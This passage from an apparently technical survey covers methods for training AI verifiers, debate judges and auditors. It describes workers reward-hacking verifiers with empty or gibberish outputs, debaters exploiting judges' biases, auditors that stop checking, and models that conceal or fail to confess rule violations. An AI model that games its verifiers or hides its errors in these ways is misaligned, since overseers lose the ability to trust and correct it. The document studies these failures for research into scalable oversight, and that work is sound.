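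In the other two pairings, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The critics in these pairings were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a builder can test both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

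Debate has had some success with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the true statement from a pair rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help, with 51.3% choosing correctly before and 48.8% after.

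This is an improvement, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and a judge that unreliable would give debaters a noisy reward. Untrained AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Rhetoric also sways people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length. The rewriting shifted judgements towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

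Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than the rhetoric they tested. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, such as B's long critiques at DeepMind.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In theory, debate can settle questions far beyond the judge's ability, because the debaters narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose debater A claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. A has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Debater B picks a half with a wrong count, A divides it again, and after about ten rounds the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

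This works only if B can tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges in which that assumption failed, because a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Debater A nevertheless claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that this is false for some range, but finding that range would mean factoring the number, which is impractical. Debater B has to challenge one range, and will probably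 pick the wrong one and lose. A code reviewer is in a similar position when a program is clearly unreliable but no particular line looks wrong.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy, *prover-estimator debate*, in which B doesn't have to find the flaw. A, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can check.

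Suppose B gives the final subclaim a probability *p*, and *z* is 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not. A's reward is *z* − *p* for saying "too low", *p* − *z* for saying "too high" and 0 for saying "about right". B's reward is the negative of A's. Earlier rounds work in much the same way, except that they compare B's probability with the one implied by B's estimates for the next set of subclaims.

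In a simplified version of the prime example, A splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor, and claims that each range contains none. B says that exactly one of these claims is false and gives each a 0.9 chance of being true. If A can't locate the factor either, it picks a true claim nine times out of ten. Saying that B's probability is "too low" then earns A 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 on average, and saying "too high" also earns 0. A also earns an initial reward that depends on how likely B thinks A's answer is, but B can give "prime" a probability close to zero.

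Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest A can guarantee itself a certain average payoff. They also prove that B can keep a dishonest A's average payoff low while using not too much more computing power than A. The guarantee for an honest A requires two assumptions, in addition to reliable human judgements at the end:

- A can correctly answer every subclaim that its argument might reach.
- The argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to change its conclusion.

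An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a proof has 100 steps and fails when any step is wrong, *ρ* is 100.

B can defeat a correct but unstable argument by expressing a little doubt about many of its subclaims. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. A needs only one stable argument for a true claim, but for some true claims A may not be able to find one.

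The guarantees may also be hard to use in training. If A splits its claim through *d* levels, an honest A is sure to earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1/4,096, a very weak training signal. The bound on B's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. When *q* is 10, that factor is about a billion. A revised version from July 2026 also corrects an error in the original definition of stability that undermined the main theorem.

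### Learning what the judge accepts

Earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, without seeing the true answers.

In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and A chooses an answer and one of two arguments. With the strong argument, the judge gives the right verdict whatever B replies. With the weak one, the verdict follows B's reply. If B always agrees with A, there is a one-in-four chance that A starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins every round and never learns the truth. If B always disagrees, A makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before it settles on the right answer.

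These two versions of B are equally good by worst-case loss, because a proposer with an irrefutable argument always beats both. Lechner and colleagues instead count only the losses B could have avoided, which favours the version that disagrees.

Opposition isn't always best. In another example, opposed debaters scored in this way can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth are wrong at most once. This favours a shared objective, but that objective is the number of wrong answers, which nobody can observe during training. A builder who used the judge's approval instead would again be rewarding B for staying silent.

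A judge's mistakes can also do disproportionate harm. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, the learner's error rate can fall to nearly the rate of wrong labels. But Lechner and colleagues prove that in some debates each wrong verdict can cause several wrong answers, even when the debaters cooperate.

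## Verifiers rewarded for accuracy while trained beside the worker

Debate and prover-verifier games set the worker against its monitor. A common compromise is to train the worker and the verifier side by side, sometimes in one model, without this conflict. The verifier is rewarded when its verdict matches a label for whether the worker's output was correct. The label usually comes from an answer key for mathematics and from a set of tests for code.

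A verifier with this reward gains nothing by approving a program it predicts will fail, however much a revision would hurt the team. The first stage of Critique-RL already rewarded a critic for its verdicts, but kept the worker frozen. Here the worker is also training, so the verifier must judge outputs that keep changing.

### Why the verifier keeps training

A worker can learn to exploit a frozen verifier's mistakes, although training the verifier first and then freezing it would be simpler. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with known answers. A script compared each of the model's answers with the known one. Scripts often reject right answers written in an unusual form, so a small language model rechecked the answers the script rejected.

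The researchers tested an off-the-shelf model as the verifier, then the same model after extra training for that role. On a fixed test set, the extra training raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of right answers it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62. But during the worker's training, the reward from this improved verifier surged after about 450 steps, while the reward according to GPT-4o, used as an outside check, lagged and later fell steeply. The worker had learned to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish.

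The worker's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.6% with the improved verifier, 57.3% with the off-the-shelf one and 55.0% with the script alone. Accuracy on a fixed test set was therefore a poor predictor of which verifier would be safe to train against. The off-the-shelf verifier's result may have been luck, because it accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of the researchers' own attacks, and they suspect their worker was too weak to find this exploit.

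A frozen verifier can remain reliable. Huang and colleagues used one that gives a verdict without first writing any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. But a builder can't easily know in advance which weaknesses a worker will find. If the verifier keeps training on the worker's latest outputs, graded against an answer key, the opening brace will be marked wrong and the verifier can learn to reject it.

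### Collapse towards the more common verdict

A reward for accuracy also has a trivial solution. A verifier that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones does best by always giving whichever verdict is more often correct, like an agent in the peer-review game that can't see its partner's log. That means approving everything from a strong worker and rejecting everything from a weak one. Rejecting everything is the opposite of the always-yes collapse in models that grade themselves.

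*RL Tango* (2025) describes the first case. Its worker and verifier are separate 7-billion-parameter models that train in turn, with one verifier update for every three worker updates. The worker solves a mathematics problem in steps. The verifier judges each step and then the whole solution, and earns a reward of 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus a bonus for correct formatting. The worker's reward combines the answer key with the verifier's judgements of its steps. Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to reject every solution, which made its feedback on individual steps useless to the worker.

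The remedy gives verdicts on each kind of solution, right or wrong, a weight inversely proportional to the square root of how often that kind occurs, so verdicts on the rarer kind count more. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, a verdict on a right solution counts √(90/10) = 3 times as much as a verdict on a wrong one. This lowers the probability of being right above which the verifier should approve a solution from 50% to 25%, where 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. A verifier that can't tell right solutions from wrong ones should still reject everything, since only 10% are right, but it now needs much weaker evidence to approve one.

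With the remedy in place, the worker averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when it trained on the answer key alone. Some of the individual gains are less dramatic than they look. On AIME 2025, for example, accuracy doubled because the worker solved six of the 30 problems instead of three. The verifier improved too. Its F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find errors in individual steps, was 43.9, compared with 32.6 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. These gains come from the whole design, so they don't show how much the reweighting contributed.

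A smaller experiment in *RL Tango* supports training the worker and verifier together. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a list. When the researchers froze the verifier, the worker ended up less accurate than one with no verifier, because bad feedback misled it early on. When they froze the worker instead, the verifier soon stopped improving.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more destructive collapse in one of its baselines. There was no answer key, so one model answered each question many times and its most common answer served as the label. The same model also judged its solutions and revised any that it rejected. In the baseline, which combined two existing methods, the model came to reject and revise nearly every solution, right or wrong, and the accuracy of its final answers fell from about 45% to almost zero. Its first attempts broke down as well,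 since the same parameters produced them.

They attribute this to the variety of the solutions as well as their numbers. Solutions that reach the most common answer tend to resemble each other, while wrong solutions differ in many ways, so the model learned a lot about wrong solutions and little about right ones. *CoVerRL* itself trains the verifier on equal numbers of solutions labelled right and wrong, but it also changes the training algorithm, so the comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

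Across three small models, *CoVerRL* raised average final accuracy by 4.7 to 5.9 points compared with training on the majority vote without a verifier. The accuracy of the largest model's verdicts on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. When Pan and colleagues turned off the verifier's reasoning before answering, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to a bare verdict within 100 steps, and the verdicts were much less accurate.

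Training a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions can lead to many false alarms once training is over. Suppose such a verifier misjudges 10% of each kind, and its worker is now right 95% of the time. Out of 100 solutions, it will flag on average 4.5 of the 5 wrong ones and 9.5 of the 95 right ones, so about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. A builder can correct for this by raising the threshold for flagging, but only if the verifier gives a usable score and not just a verdict of right or wrong.

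### Middling scores and empty programs

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs. The model gives each program in a pair a score *v* between 0 and 1. The label *y* is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. *V1* describes two ways this training went wrong.

In the "safe bet collapse", the verifier gives every program a score near 0.5. Suppose the reward is 1 − |*v* − *y*|, where *v* is the score and *y* is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. A score of 0.5 then always earns 0.5. For a program that is equally likely to pass or fail, a score of 1 earns either 1 or 0, which also averages 0.5. A verifier that can't tell good programs from bad ones therefore loses nothing on average by scoring them all 0.5.

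The remedy gives no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the label. A score of 0.5 earns 0, while a confident guess averages 0.5. But the verifier can no longer earn a reward for expressing moderate doubt. If it estimates that a program has a 70% chance of passing, a score of 0.7 earns nothing whatever the tests show. To be rewarded when the program passes, it has to output at least 0.8.

The other failure, the empty solution loop, involves the worker. An empty program is wrong but very easy to judge, and the same model receives the rewards for both roles. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious attempt at a hard problem passes 10% of the time and that the verifier judges such attempts correctly 60% of the time. If the two rewards have equal weight, a serious attempt earns 0.7 on average, while an empty program earns 0 from the tests and 1 for the easy verdict. The verifier has its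 own reward, but the worker benefits from it too, so both roles can again gain while the user gets a worse result.

Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program, so two empty programs earn no verification reward. With both remedies, the model's first attempts beat those of a model trained only to write programs by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 on CodeContests. Both models generated eight pieces of text per problem in training, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. The ordinary model wrote eight programs, while the other wrote four programs and four judgements.

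### Two objectives in one model

In *V1* the two objectives are added together at every step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, kept them apart. During solving steps, their model earned a reward for right answers. During judging steps, it earned one for correctly classifying answers it had written itself, and half of the answers in each batch were right. The table gives average accuracy at solving problems on six mathematics benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen model:

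| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between the two objectives beat mixing them in every step at all three model sizes, though by as little as 0.9 points. More surprisingly, a model trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as one trained to solve them, and at the largest size it used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to notice its own mistakes early. In support of this, it recovered more often when they gave it the start of a solution with planted errors.

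Training on solving improved judging less than training on judging improved solving. Each model judged solutions written by a different model. Training on solving alone changed the accuracy of these verdicts by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points from the smallest model to the largest, while training on judging raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0. A builder therefore can't assume that a better worker will also be a better verifier. At 7 billion parameters, however, the largest size tested, the two kinds of training improved judging by nearly the same amount.

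### A separate reward with the same information

All of these verifiers have a different loss from the worker, but as in prover-verifier games, a different loss doesn't help them catch hidden faults if their labels come from tests that miss those faults. In *V1*, the tests that score the programs also supply the verifier's labels, so a reviewer trained this way would get no reward for flagging the leap-year program.

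Consider again the 100 suspicious programs from the coding example, of which 10 would fail the tests, 40 have hidden faults and 50 are sound. Flagging earns the team 0.65 on average. The table compares a shared score with a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the test result:

| What the reviewer does | Shared score | Reward for matching the tests | Faulty programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
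| Approves everything | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Predicts the test results | 96.5 | 100 | 40 |
| Flags every real fault | 82.5 | 60 | 0 |

Under either reward, the reviewer scores highest by predicting the test results, which lets through all 40 hidden faults. The separate reward, for matching the tests, penalizes honesty more: a reviewer that flags every real fault loses 40 points under it, compared with 14 under the shared score.

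An answer key has the same weakness. In the problem about the divided disk, two errors in the working cancelled out, so the final answer was right. A verifier trained as in *RL Tango* would earn its reward by approving that solution.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Tests could give identical results in two worlds, one where every passing program is correct and another where passing programs with leap-year faults are incorrect. Training would then produce the same complete record in both, including every program, test result and gradient, so an alarm based only on that record must go off equally often in each. Therefore, no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer hidden faults without risking the loss of correct programs.

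The proof assumes that the monitor's only information about correctness comes from the record. A language model also has information from earlier training, which may have included text about leap years. But a reward for matching the tests trains it to ignore that information.

Labels with haphazard errors do less damage. The majority-vote labels in *CoVerRL* were often wrong, but the verifier learned enough from them to filter out some of the incorrect ones. The accuracy of the remaining labels rose from about 75% to 88%, although the verifier caught only about half of the wrong answers it examined.

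### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

Two projects from late 2025 reward a model for assessing its own work honestly, and each separates this reward from the task reward in a different way.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to look up. They first had mathematicians score a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded a verifier more the closer its scores came to the mathematicians' scores. But the verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's explanations too, trained another model on those ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating.

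The proof-writing model then produces a proof followed by an assessment of it, including a score. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof and *s*′ is the model's own, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*,

where *m* rates the explanation in the assessment. With *m* at 1, the extreme cases are:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
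|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The reward has separate terms for the proof's quality and the model's honesty about it, but the same verifier decides both. Once the proof is written, the model therefore does best by agreeing with the verifier. That encourages honesty when the verifier is right. If the verifier has missed a fatal error, the model earns 0.76 for admitting the error and 1 for calling the proof perfect.

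Shao and colleagues reduce this problem by improving the verifier as the proofs get harder. They run it many times on each new proof, check whether the faults it reports are real, and use the results as new labels. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human scoring entirely. Experts who graded the finished system's proofs gave it full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so training with the verifier had not just taught it to write convincing but wrong proofs. But the result doesn't show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed.

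OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a cleaner separation of the two rewards. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is asked for a *confession*, a report that lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score is used to train only the confession and never changes the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning by comparing confessions to an anonymous tip line, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes. A model that cheated can be rewarded for reporting itself and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

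In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the word counts did not match the labels. Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed.

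Another OpenAI experiment seems to contradict the argument about separate information. A weak, easily fooled model judged both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that exploited the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

This likely happened because the worker supplied the missing information by admitting how it had cheated. The judge could check an admission that pointed to the trick, even if it would never have found the trick on its own. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge.

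Confessions can't help with faults the worker doesn't know about, and most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. A coder that doesn't know the leap-year rule, for example, can't confess to breaking it. Confessions may also fail to reveal subtle cheating. Suppose a judge would notice a concealed shortcut 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a true admission and mark it wrong 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by not confessing.

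### Labels from outside the tests

Someone has to look for faults that neither the tests nor the worker can reveal. Moya and colleagues studied *audits*, which show whether an output that passed the automatic check was correct. Their small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the automatic check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could easily pass by copying it.

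After 20 rounds of ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then used audits to make known errors less likely, while removing any part of the update that would slow growth in the pass rate. Probability taken from wrong answers that passed therefore had to go to correct ones. When they audited every passing answer, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

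This result is encouraging for partial auditing, but the audits were always right and the task had one obvious loophole. Real faults are more varied, and a random sample might contain few examples of each.

These audits corrected the worker directly. A builder who uses them to train a verifier has to combine them carefully with the test results. Suppose audits cover a quarter of the programs that pass, chosen at random, and the rest keep the label "correct". Three quarters of the programs with leap-year faults still have the wrong label. A verifier rewarded for matching the labels earns 0.75 on average by approving such a program and 0.25 by flagging it, so it learns to approve them all. To reverse this, the builder has to train the verifier on audited programs alone or give each audited label more than three times the weight of an unaudited one.

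## Auditors paid for each error they catch

When most of the work is good, a verifier rewarded for accuracy can do well by approving everything. A developer could instead reward the verifier only for the errors it finds. It would then get nothing for approving everything, but it would also get little reward if the agent it checks rarely makes errors.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in law enforcement. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Enforcers respond to incentives too, and Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that private enforcers keep the fines paid by the offenders they convict. An enforcer who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs, as Landes and Posner (1974) explain in *The Private Enforcement of Law*.

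In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to an auditor and a worker, which they call the solver. They assume only that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, not that models think about punishment.

### When auditing stops paying

The worker gives an answer, and the auditor either lets it through or audits it. An audit triggers a costly review that settles whether the answer is good. Catching a bad answer earns the auditor *C*, auditing a good one costs it a penalty *f*, and every audit costs *k*. If the worker behaves well with probability *p*, an audit earns on average

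(1 − *p*)*C* − *pf* − *k* = *C* − *k* − *p*(*C* + *f*).

Letting the answer through earns 0, so auditing pays only while this margin is positive.

Suppose the auditor gains 1 for each error it catches, and loses 0.1 for each audit and 0.5 for each false alarm. If the worker behaves well with probability *p*, the auditor's average reward per audit is 0.9 − 1.5*p*. This is 0.15 when *p* is 50%, zero at 60%, and −0.30 at 80%. Above 60%, training therefore pushes the auditor to stop auditing.

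A bigger catch reward raises this threshold, but the reward has to grow quickly, much like the penalty in the peer-review game. Auditing a worker that behaves well 90% of the time is worthwhile only if the catch reward is above 5.5, and at 99% the reward must be above 59.5. If the worker never misbehaves, no finite reward is enough.

### Why the worker relapses

In the model, the worker also gains something by misbehaving, perhaps because other parts of its training reward a confident wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty. Suppose this gain is 0.5. The worker also receives 1 for any answer that passes an audit or isn't audited, and −1 when an audit finds a fault. If the auditor checks a share *a* of the answers, misbehaving adds 0.5 to the worker's reward and subtracts 2*a* on average, so the worker does better by behaving well only when *a* is above 25%.

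If the worker behaves well 80% of the time and the auditor checks half of its answers, auditing loses money, so the audit rate falls. Once it drops below 25%, the worker gains by misbehaving and does so more often. When the worker's good behaviour drops below 60%, auditing becomes profitable again and the cycle restarts.

Neither agent can settle on a single action. If the worker always behaved, the auditor would stop checking, and the worker would then misbehave. Constant misbehaviour would lead the auditor to check every time, which would make the worker behave again. In the only equilibrium, the worker behaves 60% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of the time. Training generally won't bring the agents to that point, because a small change in one agent's rate changes which action is better for the other, and the two rates can keep circling the equilibrium.

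In this equilibrium, raising the punishment for a faulty answer from −1 to −4 cuts the audit rate from 25% to 10%, but the worker still behaves well only 60% of the time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's rate depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. In laboratory experiments with people that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment reduced inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

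Blockchain researchers, who study systems where strangers are paid to check each other's computations, call the underlying problem the *Verifier's Dilemma*. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checker are both always honest if checking costs something, verdicts are only pass or fail, and honest work always passes.

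That last condition matters because language models often make honest mistakes. In the example, the auditor always gains by auditing if an honest worker gets more than 40% of its answers wrong. With a catch reward of 10, an honest error rate of about 6% is enough. The cycle is therefore mainly a concern when workers rarely make honest mistakes. It also disappears if the worker gains nothing by misbehaving, since it then has no reason to relapse when the audits stop.

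### Adjusting the rewards during training

Because no fixed set of rewards holds both agents at good behaviour with few audits, Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as the agents learn. The designer first states how much each outcome is worth:

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no flag | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 |
| Worker abstains | 0.1 |
| Right answer, flagged | −0.3 |
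| Wrong answer, no flag | −1.0 |

The agents' rewards are separate from these values. An outer loop searches for rewards that lead the agents to outcomes the designer values. It picks one of eight *reward profiles*, each a complete list of rewards and penalties for both agents, and trains the worker and then the auditor under it. It then measures the average value of their behaviour on held-out problems and uses the result to choose the next profile.

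The loop chooses a profile by *Thompson sampling*. It keeps an estimate of each profile's value, adds random noise that is larger for profiles it has tried less, and picks the profile with the highest total. Older results count for less, since a profile that helped a weak worker may not help a strong one.

### The coding experiment

The researchers tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. The worker writes a program or abstains. The auditor sees the program and either writes a one-line test meant to expose a bug or abstains. Reference tests determine whether the program is correct. The adaptive run had 80 rounds, each with 75 training steps for the worker and 75 for the auditor.

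There were three main baselines. One trained the worker alone, for the same total number of steps. Another trained both agents on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, with the auditor earning 1 for catching a wrong program or leaving a right one alone. The last kept the default profile throughout. A right program always earned the worker 1, but the other rewards differed. The final column gives the share of held-out attempts that ended in a wrong program, which the researchers call the hallucination rate:

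| Training | Abstaining | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
| Both, fixed 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Both, fixed default | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Both, adaptive | 0.1 to 0.55 | −1.8 to −0.4 | −0.55 to 0.35 | 28.6% |

The adaptive rate is 52% lower than the best baseline's. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, the adaptive rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84.0% for fixed 0-or-1 rewards.

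Nearly all of this improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers forced the adaptively trained worker to attempt every problem, it got 58% of the held-out ones wrong, about the same as the baselines. But it had learned when to abstain, because its forced answers were wrong on 86% of the problems it would normally have skipped. This skill is useful, but two of the baselines had no reason to learn it, because a wrong program got the same reward as abstaining.

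Rewarding the worker for abstaining didn't work either. In a variant of the worker-only baseline that gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, the worker abstained on 97.5% of the held-out problems and on all 400 from LiveCodeBench. This was probably far from the best policy, since attempting a problem had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success was above 10%. The worker may have got stuck because, once it had almost stopped attempting problems, training had few successes to reinforce. A monitor that rarely flags can get stuck in the same way.

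The run with the default profile is the most relevant to monitors. By round 46, its auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. A wrong program then earned the worker 0.1, the same as abstaining, so guessing was never worse than abstaining. If the auditor had still been catching half of the wrong programs, guessing would have been better than abstaining only when the chance of success was above about 38%.

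Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's abstaining to the worker's improvement, since checking earns less reward when most programs are correct. But about 60% of the worker's held-out attempts were still wrong at the end of that run. The default rewards may also explain the abstaining. The auditor's penalty was 2 for an invalid test and 0.15 for a test that missed a bug, but zero for abstaining on a wrong program. Suppose, hypothetically, that the auditor's tests catch 30% of wrong programs, miss 50% and are invalid 20% of the time. Testing a program that is certainly wrong then earns an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.175, which is worse than abstaining. An auditor that isn't very good at writing tests could therefore stop testing even if the worker never improved.

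It is also unclear how much the adaptive choice of rewards mattered. Over the 80 rounds, the loop used each profile 8 to 11 times, which is close to taking turns, and its final estimates of the profiles' values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Changing profiles might help just because some of them penalise an auditor for staying silent about a wrong program. The baselines didn't include a run that switched profiles at random, which would have tested this, and each method had only one training run.

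In a comment on *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post by Elad Hazan, one of the researchers, a reader suggested another good test: let the loop reach a good state, then freeze the rewards and see whether the agents relapse. This would directly test the model's central prediction.

The results show clearer improvement in the worker than in the auditor. When the researchers paired workers and auditors from different stages of training, later workers mostly did better, but auditors were most valuable on average at round 22 and slightly less so by the end. In another experiment, the worker revised its program after reading the auditor's test. The adaptive pair repaired 10 programs and broke 13, while the pair trained on fixed 0-or-1 rewards repaired 15 and broke 4.

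### Counting the errors nobody caught

The outer loop needs an accurate count of missed errors, so it has to distinguish a wrong program that gets no flag, which the designer values at −1, from a right one, valued at 1. Reference tests made this distinction for every program in the experiment. In a subject without such tests, both would look like answers the auditor approved.

The number of errors an auditor catches doesn't show how strictly it checks. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, study an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspector detects. Few detections could mean that strict inspection has deterred almost everyone, or that lax inspection is missing almost every offender.

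In a simple version of their model, the share of people who offend is 1 minus the inspection rate. An inspector who checks 20% of people faces 80 offenders in every 100 and catches 16 of them. An inspector who checks 80% faces 20 offenders and also catches 16. If inspection takes effort, an inspector paid by the number of catches will prefer the 20% rate to the 80% rate. Catches peak when the inspector checks half of the people, and no payment based on catches alone can induce a higher rate. Doubling the penalty lowers that maximum to 25%, and half of the people still offend. With some other distributions of the gains from crime, harsher penalties lead to more offences.

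The inspector in this model anticipates how people will react, a skill that training against a frozen worker gives an auditor no incentive to learn. But when an auditor stops flagging errors, a builder still can't tell whether the worker has improved or the auditor has stopped looking.

Reference tests don't solve this for faults they miss. If a program passed the tests but had a leap-year fault, the auditor would earn nothing under the default profile for exposing it and 0.05 for abstaining.

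### Random reviews and planted errors

A simpler remedy, which Agarwal and colleagues describe but don't test, is to review some answers even if the auditor doesn't flag them. A trusted judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones, without the agents knowing which. When a random review exposes an error the auditor missed, both agents can receive a penalty.

A fixed review rate makes harsher punishment effective again, because the rate doesn't fall as the worker improves. In the earlier example, if the punishment is −5 and the judge reviews 10% of unflagged answers, a worker that misbehaves loses at least 0.6 on average and gains only 0.5, so it has reason to behave even if the auditor never flags anything.

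The reviews also give the auditor a reason to keep flagging. With a penalty of 20 for each exposed miss, flagging remains worthwhile until the worker behaves well about 83% of the time, rather than 60%. The reviews also provide a noisy estimate of missed errors. If 1% of unflagged answers are wrong, reviewing 100 of them will expose about one error. The scheme still needs a judge who can recognise the errors.

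Planting errors avoids that last requirement, because whoever plants an error knows it is there. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes a payment system called TrueBit that is based on this idea. People who are paid to check may not check carefully, and a bounty for finding bugs doesn't attract people who expect to find none. TrueBit therefore occasionally pays a worker to submit a wrong answer and offers a large prize for finding it.

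A builder can use the auditor's margin to work out how many errors to plant. If the worker is always right, planted errors have to make up more than 40% of what the auditor sees when the reward for a catch is 1, but about 6% is enough when the reward is 10. Planting errors is easy in training, where a model can insert bugs into good programs, as in Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment.

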